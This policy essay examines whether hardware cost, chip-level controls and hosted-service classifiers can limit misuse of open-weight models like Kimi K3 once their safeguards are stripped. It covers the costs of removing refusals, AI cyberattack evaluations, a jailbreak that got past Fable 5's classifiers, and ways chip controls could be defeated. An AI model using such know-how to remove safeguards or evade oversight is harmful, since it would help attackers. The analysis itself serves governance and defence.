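They argue that four properties make compute easier to control. It is detectable, because large-scale training and deployment often take thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because the owner of a physical chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and measure their computing power. Its supply is also concentrated, because a handful of companies dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the circuits.

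All this applies much more to a data centre with 10,000 accelerators than to a single server. Sastry and colleagues concede that individual copies of a model need relatively little compute, which makes it extremely hard to detect the computers running them. They expect compute governance to work less well on small deployments, especially when the weights are public. They also recommend exempting small-scale computing from such controls, partly to protect privacy. The barrier's strength therefore depends on how much hardware one useful copy of a dangerous model needs.

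### What Kimi K3 needs

Kimi K3 is a demanding test because it was the largest known open-weight model when Moonshot AI published its weights on 27 July 2026. It also performed nearly as well as the best closed models of the time. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that it scored 57 on an index of nine tests of economically useful work, compared with 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

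Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights and a 4-bit storage format. At half a byte each, the weights alone should take up 1.4 terabytes (TB). The download is 1.56 TB, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), partly because some parts of the model use 16 bits per weight. It fits on an ordinary 2 TB drive and takes about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection.

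Running the model quickly is much harder, because all the weights have to fit in the accelerators' own memory, with room left for the text the model is working on. Eight accelerators with 288 gigabytes (GB) each have 2,304 GB in total, which leaves about 740 GB after loading the weights. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, describes the model as barely fitting on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators. The model needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s.

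Moonshot AI recommends far more hardware, at least 64 accelerators, in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). That advice is about efficiency, which matters to a company with many customers, but someone who wants one private copy can ignore it.

Hardly anyone has eight such accelerators at home, but people can rent them. Hyperstack, a cloud company, published a guide to running Kimi K3 on 32 of Nvidia's much older H100s for $64 an hour, or $2 per accelerator. That comes to $1,536 a day, or about $46,000 for 30 days. This is only a rough estimate, since it is one seller's price for hardware that the vLLM developers did not recommend for the model. But it shows that many people could afford to run one of the world's most capable open-weight models for an hour.

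Training such a model costs far more. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system costs more than $100 million, and $100 million would rent Hyperstack's 32 accelerators for 178 years. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that publishing a model's weights lets other people use it without the compute needed to train it. Those users still have to pay to run the model, but that barrier is tiny by comparison.

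### Altering one copy, running one copy and running thousands

Altering a model, running it and running it at large scale require very different amounts of compute, so no single hardware figure describes the barrier.

Altering Kimi K3 takes more than the single GPU that was enough for the Llama models, because the accelerators have to hold a much larger file. If it took a week on the 32 rented H100s, it would cost about $10,750, or a little over $1 per person if 10,000 people used the model without its safeguards.

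Even if an attacker had to retrain every weight in Kimi K3, a state or a large criminal group could afford it. By a common rule of thumb, full retraining takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. For Kimi K3 that is 45 TB, or 560 H100s, at a cost of $1,120 an hour or about $188,000 for a week. Removing refusals normally changes far less of a model than this. Software isn't an obstacle either, since open tools for training the model further were available on the day of its release, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026).

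| Use of Kimi K3 | H100 accelerators | Cost at $2 an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Altering it, if this takes a week | 32 | $10,750, paid once |
| Running one copy for a day | 32 | $1,536 |
| Running 1,000 copies for a day | 32,000 | $1.5 million |

Running a thousand copies would require 32,000 accelerators and cost about $560 million a year, even if a provider could be found that would rent them out without asking about their use. The properties Sastry and colleagues describe are real advantages at this scale, because such an operation needs large buildings, a great deal of electricity and suppliers who know their customer.

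However, many users can share one copy of a model. When NVIDIA (2026) tested its own converted version of Kimi K3 on eight B300s, it set the server to handle up to 32 requests at once. With that setting, 32 such servers, with 256 accelerators in total, could serve about a thousand people at the same time, although each would get slower answers than someone with a server to themselves.

### Renting and sharing

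A person who wants a few long answers could rent the hardware for an hour instead of a whole day, so their *c* is about $64 plus the effort of setting up the model. The setup may deter more people than the price. They would need an account with a cloud company, a way to pay, and enough skill to get several linked servers working together. But the vLLM developers publish ready-made settings for Kimi K3, and AI agents can increasingly do the rest.

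Renting is a poor bargain for anyone who only wants the unmodified model. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens. Ignoring input charges, someone renting the H100s for $1,536 a day would have to generate over 102 million tokens a day to get a lower price per token. That is nearly 1,200 tokens a second, more than three times the fastest single-user speed vLLM reported, which was measured on newer hardware. A lone renter is therefore paying mainly for privacy and the freedom to change the model, and misusers may value both highly.

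If 32 people shared the rented machines at once, each would pay only $2 an hour. Somebody could also offer Kimi K3 with its safeguards removed as a hosted service, so that customers needed only a web browser. This would remove most of the hardware barrier for them, just as copying an altered model saves others the cost of altering it themselves.

An operator can set up a service of this kind without the developer's help. Umans, a company that hosts AI models, began serving the ordinary version of Kimi K3 on the day of its release. It writes in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that it had no deal with the developer, Moonshot, and no advance briefing, and that it used only the public download and software it was already running. A malicious operator could have started from the same download.

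Still, a hosted service is easier to find than a file on a private drive. It has customers, payments and a hosting provider, and the police can seize its machines or persuade the provider to cut it off. Large models may therefore concentrate misuse in a few visible services. But closing one of them does not destroy the weights. In NVIDIA's test, a server took about 18 minutes to start once the file was in place, so an operator with a backup and another supplier could be running again the same day.

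### Older and slower machines

A person who avoids cloud companies can still run a very large model, but slowly. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its weights are divided into groups called experts, and it uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token. In all, it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights per token, or about 52 GB at 4 bits each.

Because the server reads only the weights it needs for the next token, the whole file can sit in the cheap, ordinary memory of an old server. A typical older server processor can read about 200 GB a second, so it could produce at most about four tokens, or three words, a second. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, by a Hugging Face user, proposes a similar set-up with two older processors and a graphics card to share the work.

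At four tokens a second, an answer that takes 10,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, would arrive after about 42 minutes. That would irritate an office worker, but someone planning a crime over several months could tolerate it. Long autonomous tasks can take far more tokens, up to 100 million for a simulated cyberattack. Most of these are probably text that the model reads repeatedly, but generating even 1% of them would take nearly three days, and the old server would also be slow at reading.

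Compressing Kimi K3 further, to 2 bits per weight, would help a little by shrinking it to about 700 GB, but that is still far more memory than a home computer has, and the answers would probably get worse. Slow hardware protects much better against an AI agent that attacks networks for hours than against a person who wants advice.

vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) also lists two servers of Nvidia's older H200 accelerators as a tested way to run the model. Chips last for years, and when large companies replace them they often sell the old ones. London's sewers protected more people because they lasted, but a long-lived chip gives more people the means to run a stripped model. The concentration of the chip industry restricts who can get new accelerators and does much less about those already sold.

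### What an attacker would get for the money

In July 2026, a few days before Kimi K3's weights came out, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they describe it as clearly behind the best closed models but already dangerous to weakly defended targets.

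One test asked models to turn each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a working attack, with partial credit for progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in this field a month earlier, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

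The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 computers, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. Kimi K3 got about halfway on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded from this that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network.

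A one-in-ten success rate is less reassuring when attempts are cheap. AISI estimates that an attempt of the same length with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. On the index of economically useful work, Kimi K3 cost about twice as much per task as GLM-5.2. If the same ratio holds for cyberattacks, ten attempts with Kimi K3 would cost about $900, which is probably less than an expert would charge for 20 hours of work.

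That calculation is in some ways too favorable to the attacker. The simulated network had no defenders, was deliberately built with a route to the end, and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. In a real company, the first few failures might alert someone. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could be much higher or lower than 10%.

The joint assessment also covers only cyberattacks, and it is already dated. Anyone with hardware for Kimi K3 can probably run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size and much better at hacking, so a given amount of hardware now provides more hacking ability than it did in July.

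### Smaller models catch up

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. The access effect is that training a model to a given level of performance costs less, and the performance effect is that the biggest spenders can train better models than before. New abilities therefore tend to appear first in the largest developers' models and reach other people later.

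According to the cited figures, the computing power that a dollar buys in AI accelerators doubled about every two years, and the computation needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy halved every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.6 a year. That is close to the actual fall for one such classifier, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or a factor of about 3.8 a year. Image classifiers are much simpler than today's language models, so these figures are better evidence of how costs fall than of how fast they fall now.

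AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which predates its tests of Kimi K3. The best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 came within four months of the closed models on short tasks and within seven on simulated networks. AISI cautions that these results don't show whether open-weight models will match the larger jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

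Costs fell over the same short period. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on AISI's short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Prices partly reflect what companies choose to charge, and V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network, so efficiency probably improved by less than the 45-fold difference in price.

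AISI tested leading open-weight models, so its delay of four to seven months doesn't apply to models that fit on a home computer, which presumably lag further behind. Kimi K3's file is about 49 times as large as the 32 GB of memory on a top gaming card. If the memory needed to match Kimi K3's ability halved every year, a model that good would fit on such a card in about five and a half years. If it fell by three quarters every year, this would take less than three years.

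In some fields, a dangerous model is already much smaller. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b nearly matched the company's leading closed model on practical biological knowledge. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 60 GB, so it fits on a single H100, which rents for $2 an hour. Sastry and colleagues also warn that narrow models trained with little compute could have dangerous abilities, for example in biology. Hardware may be almost no barrier to running such models.

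The performance effect is partly reassuring, because defenders with more compute can use better models than their attackers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the largest developers could use their best models to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about fields such as biotechnology, where attacking may be much easier than defending.

### Whether size is a safeguard

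Tse and colleagues argue that the compute and expertise needed for the largest open-weight models concentrate misuse among well-resourced actors. That is broadly right for now, but the resources required are modest. At $64 an hour, the hardware will keep out many impulsive or very poor misusers but almost no organised criminal groups. It will also keep out people who could use the model well. For example, a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software may be unable to afford Kimi K3, even though a gang attacking that software can pay for it from a single ransom.

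How much the hardware barrier helps depends heavily on the kind of harm. Fraud and spam do more damage the more messages a criminal can send, so expensive hardware limits the damage even if it can't stop the first message. But one person needs to produce a design for a dangerous pathogen only once and can then share it with everyone. Sastry and colleagues make a similar point about harms that spread beyond the place where a model runs. Running a thousand copies of Kimi K3 is expensive, but that does little to prevent these harms because one copy is enough to cause them.

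The barrier also falls over time, even if no one tries to get around it. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the $64 hour will cost $16 after four years and $4 after eight. Better software can lower the barrier faster. On the day Kimi K3 was released, vLLM offered a technique that raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on the same 16 accelerators.

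A model's size is therefore more a logistical barrier than a safeguard. It gives defenders some time and limits how much misuse can happen at once, but a developer can't count on it to keep a model stripped of its safeguards away from a determined group with a few thousand dollars. A price of $64 an hour is the same for a hospital and a ransomware gang, so concentrated hardware could do more to prevent misuse if its makers and owners refused particular customers or uses.

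## Controls built into AI chips

Chip makers could build such restrictions into the hardware, so that a chip works only in permitted places, for licensed owners or with approved models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs from a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Some would need new chips, but others might need only new firmware, the low-level software that operates a chip, because existing hardware already has some of the necessary security features.

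O'Gara and colleagues mainly want to govern the few companies that train leading models, typically on more than 100,000 accelerators. But someone with a copy of Kimi K3 stripped of its safeguards can run it on 32 rented accelerators. A control could therefore work as intended and still have little effect on stripped models.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in the chip, and the server measures how long the reply takes. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and light travels *c* kilometres a second, the chip is at most *ct*/2 kilometres away. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 1 ms is within 150 km of the server.

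Real signals are slower because they travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, follow indirect routes and wait in network equipment. Delays make a chip look further away than it is, so an owner can't fake a nearby location by delaying the reply. Singapore is more than 1,500 km from mainland China, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 ms can't be in mainland China. If the answer takes 40 ms, the chip may be in China or in Singapore with a bad connection.

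Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that this method has been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips. Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted by TechSpot, expects it to identify the country a chip is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the research centre CSET as saying that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Proving that a chip is within 20 miles of a trusted server requires a signal to make the round trip between them in about 0.2 ms, so almost every data centre would need such a server nearby.

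The reply shows the server which key was used and how far away that key could be. It doesn't show what the chip is computing or who is using it over the internet, and a chip that stays offline provides no information. The key is a number, so if someone manages to copy it out of the chip, a cheap device in Singapore can reply in place of an accelerator in Shenzhen.

### Licences that run out

O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence that could stop a chip that fails a location check. The licensing body signs a message that names one chip and sets a limit, such as 90 days or a certain number of operations. The chip checks the signature, counts down and stops at the limit. They call this offline licensing because the chip can enforce the limit without a constant connection to the licensing body.

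With 90-day licences, a smuggled chip would stop working within three months unless its new owner obtained another licence by deception. Shorter licences would disable it sooner but cause more trouble for honest owners whenever a renewal failed. If 10 million chips had 90-day licences, the licensing body would have to issue about 111,000 a day, so it would need to automate nearly all of them and could check very little about each owner.

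A licence controls who can use a chip and for how long, but not what they run on it, so a licensed owner can run a model stripped of its safeguards. The licensing body could refuse to renew the licence of anyone it caught offering such a model to the public, but it would have to learn of the offence from a source other than the licensing system.

### A second processor that checks rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a more ambitious design called flexHEG. Each device would contain a second processor, called a guarantee processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would load an agreed set of rules and check the accelerator's activity against them. Depending on the agreement, it could then sign a report for inspectors or block the activity.

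A rule might limit how many AI chips can work together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips, so that a chip can exchange data at high speed only with other approved chips. That could stop someone from secretly assembling a huge training cluster. But a limit low enough to prevent 32 H100s from running a copy of Kimi K3 stripped of its safeguards would also prevent ordinary businesses from running the original.

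The guarantee processor could enforce much more complicated rules than a licence can, but only rules about things it can measure. It could count operations or connected chips, but it couldn't determine whether a question about a virus came from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. Aarne and Petrie also concede that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of compute outside the system. They think the system could succeed anyway, because they are mainly concerned with the most powerful models.

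### Weights that only approved chips can read

Encrypting the weights is the only one of these controls that would make a model itself hard to copy. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave the company. When a customer wants to run the model, the customer's chip produces an attestation, a signed statement identifying the chip and the software it is running. The developer's server checks the attestation and sends back a decryption key that only that chip can use. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the readable version never leaves that memory.

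Anyone could still copy the encrypted file, but the copy would be useless without an approved chip. In Romer's terms, the weights would still be non-rival but would become excludable again. A hospital could run the model on its own machines and keep its patients' records there, but could not remove the safety training or pass on a working copy. Researchers would lose most of the freedom that open weights give them, and the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

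Encryption can't protect a model once its unencrypted weights are public. If Moonshot encrypted Kimi K3 now, everyone who had already downloaded it could keep using the old file. A developer has to decide to encrypt before the first release, when it may not yet know how dangerous the model is.

Even then, the protection has to hold on every approved chip, so the risk of a leak grows with the number of chips, just as the risk from an open-weight model grows with the number of people who hold it. If each chip had an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 1% with 10,000 chips and 63% with a million. A software flaw that affected all the chips would make the risk much higher. Customers could also copy some of the encrypted model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers.

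| Control | What it can establish or enforce | What it can't detect or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | A chip's key replied from within a certain distance | What the chip runs and who uses it remotely |
| Licence | Only chips with current permission keep working | What a licensed owner runs |
| flexHEG | Measurable activity follows agreed rules | Harmful use that meets the rules |
| Encrypted weights | Only attested chips can read this copy | Any use of weights already published in plain form |

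### Whether a chip could recognise a stripped model

A chip runs a model by multiplying very large tables of numbers. Removing a model's refusals changes so little of it that the chip performs almost exactly the same multiplications as before, and nothing in the numbers shows that the change is harmful.

A chip could calculate a fingerprint of a model's weights, a short code that changes completely if even one weight changes. Regulators might then keep a list of the fingerprints of known stripped models and have chips block any model on it. This would fail almost immediately, because a trivial change to a stripped model gives it a new fingerprint without affecting what it can do.

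A chip that ran only models whose fingerprints were on an approved list would work much better, because it would block every stripped model, including ones nobody had seen before. But it would also block every version fine-tuned for a legitimate purpose, such as a bank's customer service model or a translation model for a small language, because the chip can detect a change to the weights but not the reason for it.

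Regulators could let people submit fine-tuned models for approval, but someone would have to test each one. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so many honest applicants would fail. An automatic test would be cheaper, but a dishonest applicant could train a model to refuse the test questions and still answer similar ones.

Restricting a chip to approved weights wouldn't be enough either, because an attacker can leave the weights unchanged and interfere with the model while it runs, as Hossain and colleagues did in one test. The chip would have to be restricted to approved software too. People also use accelerators for climate simulations, drug discovery and film effects, and a chip limited to approved models and software would be of little use for new work in these fields. Such a restriction might suit a machine sold only to run one company's model,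 but few buyers would accept it on a general-purpose accelerator.

### How quickly new chips would replace old ones

Suppose installed compute, the total computing power of all accelerators in use, doubles every *T* months, and every chip added from today carries a control. If the total today is *C*, it will be *C* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* months. Assuming no old chips are retired, they still provide *C* of this, so the share of compute on chips with the control is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*T*). The doubling times in the table are illustrative.

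| Time since the control began | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75% | 50% | 29% |
| 3 years | 98% | 88% | 65% |
| 5 years | 99.9% | 97% | 82% |

This is fast for physical capital. A new car safety device takes much longer to reach most cars on the road. Fast growth would help most against people who need a great deal of compute. If the world's AI compute doubled every 12 months, the old chips would supply only about 3% of it after five years, and a company that wanted to train a leading model in secret would struggle to gather enough of them.

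But the old chips would still exist. If today's stock were equivalent to 10 million H100s, it could run 312,500 copies of Kimi K3 at once, now or in five years. Even if owners had scrapped 90% of the chips by then, the rest could run 31,250 copies, and a person with a stripped model needs only one. The share of chips covered is therefore a misleading measure, much as the share of intact copies was for an open-weight model.

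If the control starts *L* months from now, the stock of uncontrolled chips will first have grown to *C* × 2^(*L*/*T*). With a doubling time of 12 months, waiting one year doubles that stock and waiting four years multiplies it by 16. Coverage also depends on how much new compute carries the control. If only half does, the covered share of total compute can never exceed 50%.

### The Chip Security Act

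The United States is closer to requiring location checks than to requiring any of the other controls. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a House version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The bill would cost the government very little compared with the value of the chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated the cost at about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provided the money.

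*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would add a version of the act to the House's annual defence bill. The Commerce Department would have a year after the act became law to require a way of verifying that exported AI chips had not reached forbidden countries. This could be location checks based on signal delay, but also regular inspections or a trusted company's statement that it still has all its chips.

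Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The department could waive the act's requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met. The text also excludes chips inside the United States, so even if the act stopped all smuggling, someone in Ohio could run a model stripped of its safeguards on domestic chips without being subject to it.

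The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

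This is one politician's account of private conversations, and Foster wants the bill to pass, but other evidence supports it. Reuters reported in 2025 that independent technical experts agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies specialising in AI) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The software judges location partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

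Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and its customers so far have mostly had reason to cooperate, so the association's word "untested" is fairer than "infeasible". Nvidia can probably locate chips when their owner wants to pass the check, but its ability to locate them when the owner is trying to deceive it is much less certain.

On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding chip measures to the final defence bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported the next day that his was the last approval needed and that three bills would go in:

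- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) discussed the same three bills in November, and Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed them in July as likely additions to the Senate's version. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the final bill, and its wording could still differ from Huizenga's. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so anything in the final text is very likely to become law. But measures can be removed before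 the text is final, as happened in 2025 when Nvidia successfully lobbied against the inclusion of a similar measure, the Gain AI Act.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises how slowly the committee's version would work. Rehman has no legal background, but the dates are easy to check and are the same in Huizenga's text. If the act becomes law this month, basic checks may not be compulsory until December 2027. The department would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and could take another two to require them, so those might not arrive until the end of 2030. It could also decide not to require them at all. Rehman also points out that the bill describes inspections as "periodic" but doesn't say they must be unannounced, so owners could know when inspectors are coming and prepare for them.

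Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would introduce a further-reaching bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Even this bill would govern only who operates the chips, so models stripped of their safeguards would still run on licensed ones.

### Smuggling and tampering

Location checks most directly address smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The agency that enforces American export controls has few staff to track shipments through many companies and countries. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable checks would also help honest buyers, because the US government would have less reason to restrict sales to whole countries from which some chips are diverted.

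These benefits are smaller for smaller operations. A smuggler equipping a large training centre has to move thousands of chips, many of which would fail their next check, whereas thirty-two H100s fit in four servers. Someone who only wants to run a model stripped of its safeguards can usually rent chips legally and has no reason to smuggle them.

Owners may also attack the control itself. Aarne and Petrie list three ways to attack flexHEG devices: compromising the factory, moving devices to a secret data centre and altering them there, or secretly altering them where they are. O'Gara and colleagues think the controls may need to withstand attackers with the resources of a state. This will be hard because engineers can't prove mathematically that an enclosure will withstand physical attacks such as drilling, though they can sometimes prove that software meets its specification.

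If an attacker has to open each chip, the economics resemble those of the diesel trucks. Suppose disabling a control costs $5,000 per chip. Running one copy of Kimi K3 on 32 chips would then cost an extra $160,000, and running a thousand copies would cost an extra $160 million. A determined criminal group might pay $160,000, but almost nobody could pay $160 million without attracting attention.

A flaw in the firmware would remove this advantage. Once someone has written a program that disables the control, everyone with the same chip can use a copy, much as one removal tool now works on many models. The Chip Security Act favours software and firmware, since Huizenga's text doesn't direct the department to require new hardware for location checks. Such checks are cheaper and quicker to introduce, but easier to defeat at scale. Encrypted weights are vulnerable to both software and physical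 attacks. Even if an attacker has to open a chip by hand, doing it once could be enough, because the extracted weights are an unencrypted file that anyone can copy.

### Chips without the control

American law can reach most leading accelerators because the few companies behind them are mostly in the United States and allied countries. But it can't make a Chinese chip maker such as Huawei install American controls. More intrusive controls would give developers more reason to buy Chinese chips, if those chips were good enough. Huizenga's text includes a competitiveness waiver partly for this reason.

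The MATCH Act is meant to slow such rivals by making it harder for them to obtain manufacturing equipment. That could delay a competitor to the best American chips, but running a model stripped of its safeguards doesn't require the best chips. The AI Overwatch Act may work against chip controls in the long run. If Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's best chips, they will buy or build more Chinese chips, which won't contain American controls.

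An international agreement could cover both countries' chips if each trusted the other's design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification and put both in every device. If the processors' outputs ever differed, the device would lock. This duplication might raise the extra cost of the controls from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Aarne and Petrie consider this affordable, but the two governments would first have to agree on the specification, and they have so far found it hard to agree on which chips China may buy.

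### Surveillance and the Clipper chip

A control that lets a government see or stop what happens on a chip can also help it spy on people. O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could expose trade secrets, infringe privacy and suppress legitimate activity. The risk varies greatly between proposals. A location check reveals only a data-centre chip's approximate location, which the owner has usually told the seller anyway. A processor that inspects every model and program would reveal far more, and a government could use it to block software it disliked.

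The United States tried something similar in 1993, when the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but gave the government a way to listen. Two agencies each held half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves. The government hoped that manufacturers would adopt the chip voluntarily. Privacy groups and technology companies opposed it, few people bought telephones containing it, and the project had ended by 1996.

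Clipper also had a technical flaw. Each call carried a block of data that investigators needed to find the right key, but the checksum protecting that block had only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could find a false block with a valid checksum by trial and error. The telephone would then encrypt the call as usual, but investigators could not decrypt it. The owner of an accelerator with a location check or licence would similarly want to defeat the control while keeping the useful part of the chip working.

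Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, cited the Clipper chip in August 2025 when he argued against building kill switches or backdoors into GPUs. The precedent is a strong argument against secret or general access to what a chip is doing, but a weaker one against location checks, which don't reveal the content of anyone's work. Clipper also had to compete with encryption programs that ran on any home computer, whereas people who want to run the largest models quickly have no substitute for accelerators.

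Foreign buyers may still distrust even modest American controls. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They recommend open designs that experts from several countries can inspect, with a justification for each design choice. For flexHEG, they also propose requiring several parties to approve any change to the rules, and keeping a basic set of rules in force if the parties can't agree.

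These arrangements would also affect how long a chip control lasts. The chip is physical, but its rules are in software, and whoever holds the signing keys can change them. If a new government or new management wanted the control gone, the manufacturer could remove it from millions of chips with one update.

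## Controls at developers, cloud firms and model-hosting sites

A company that runs a model can read a request before the model answers, whereas no chip control can show whether a request is harmful. Many models also reach users through other companies, including model-hosting sites, inference providers (which run models on their own hardware and sell access) and cloud firms that rent out machines. These companies differ widely in what they can see and what they can take back.

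### Closed services

The operator of a closed service sees the most of how its model is used. In one set of tests, Anthropic had Claude Fable 5's classifiers block flagged requests outright, and the model made no progress on hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers. In normal use, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests, and the service tells the user. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with this arrangement was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8, so the public gets roughly the help it already had.

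Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them should reach only routine work. Anthropic says this is what happened in the case that led to the government's order in June. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. A new classifier blocks the technique but also interrupts more harmless coding than the old one did.

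Users tolerate so many false alarms only because the penalty is mild. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious and the classifiers flag 5% of sessions, including that one. Of the 500 flagged, 499 are innocent. Banning all 500 users would be absurd, but most of them lose little if they get a somewhat weaker model instead. Biologists lost more, because at launch the weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered most requests in their field.

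People can share a jailbreak as easily as a model stripped of its safeguards, but the operator can make every copy of the jailbreak useless by updating one classifier. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak. The scale covers how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily other people could find it.

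The operator can also switch the whole model off. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Willison (2026) was using a script to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the requests first failed at 9:59 pm, less than five hours later.

Account bans are a narrower form of withdrawal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals. The number of bans is a poor measure of dangerous misuse because it can include accounts that broke other rules, such as by using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

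Banned users often come back. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that ran nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and moved to a second set when the company banned the first. Even if identity checks caught 99% of 5,000 false accounts, 50 would get through. In another case, a criminal used a stolen access key for about three weeks. But attackers who rely on a company's hosted model have to keep buying or stealing access, while someone with their own copy of a model stripped of its safeguards does not. Bans therefore raise the cost of every further use of the hosted model, which hurts large operations most.

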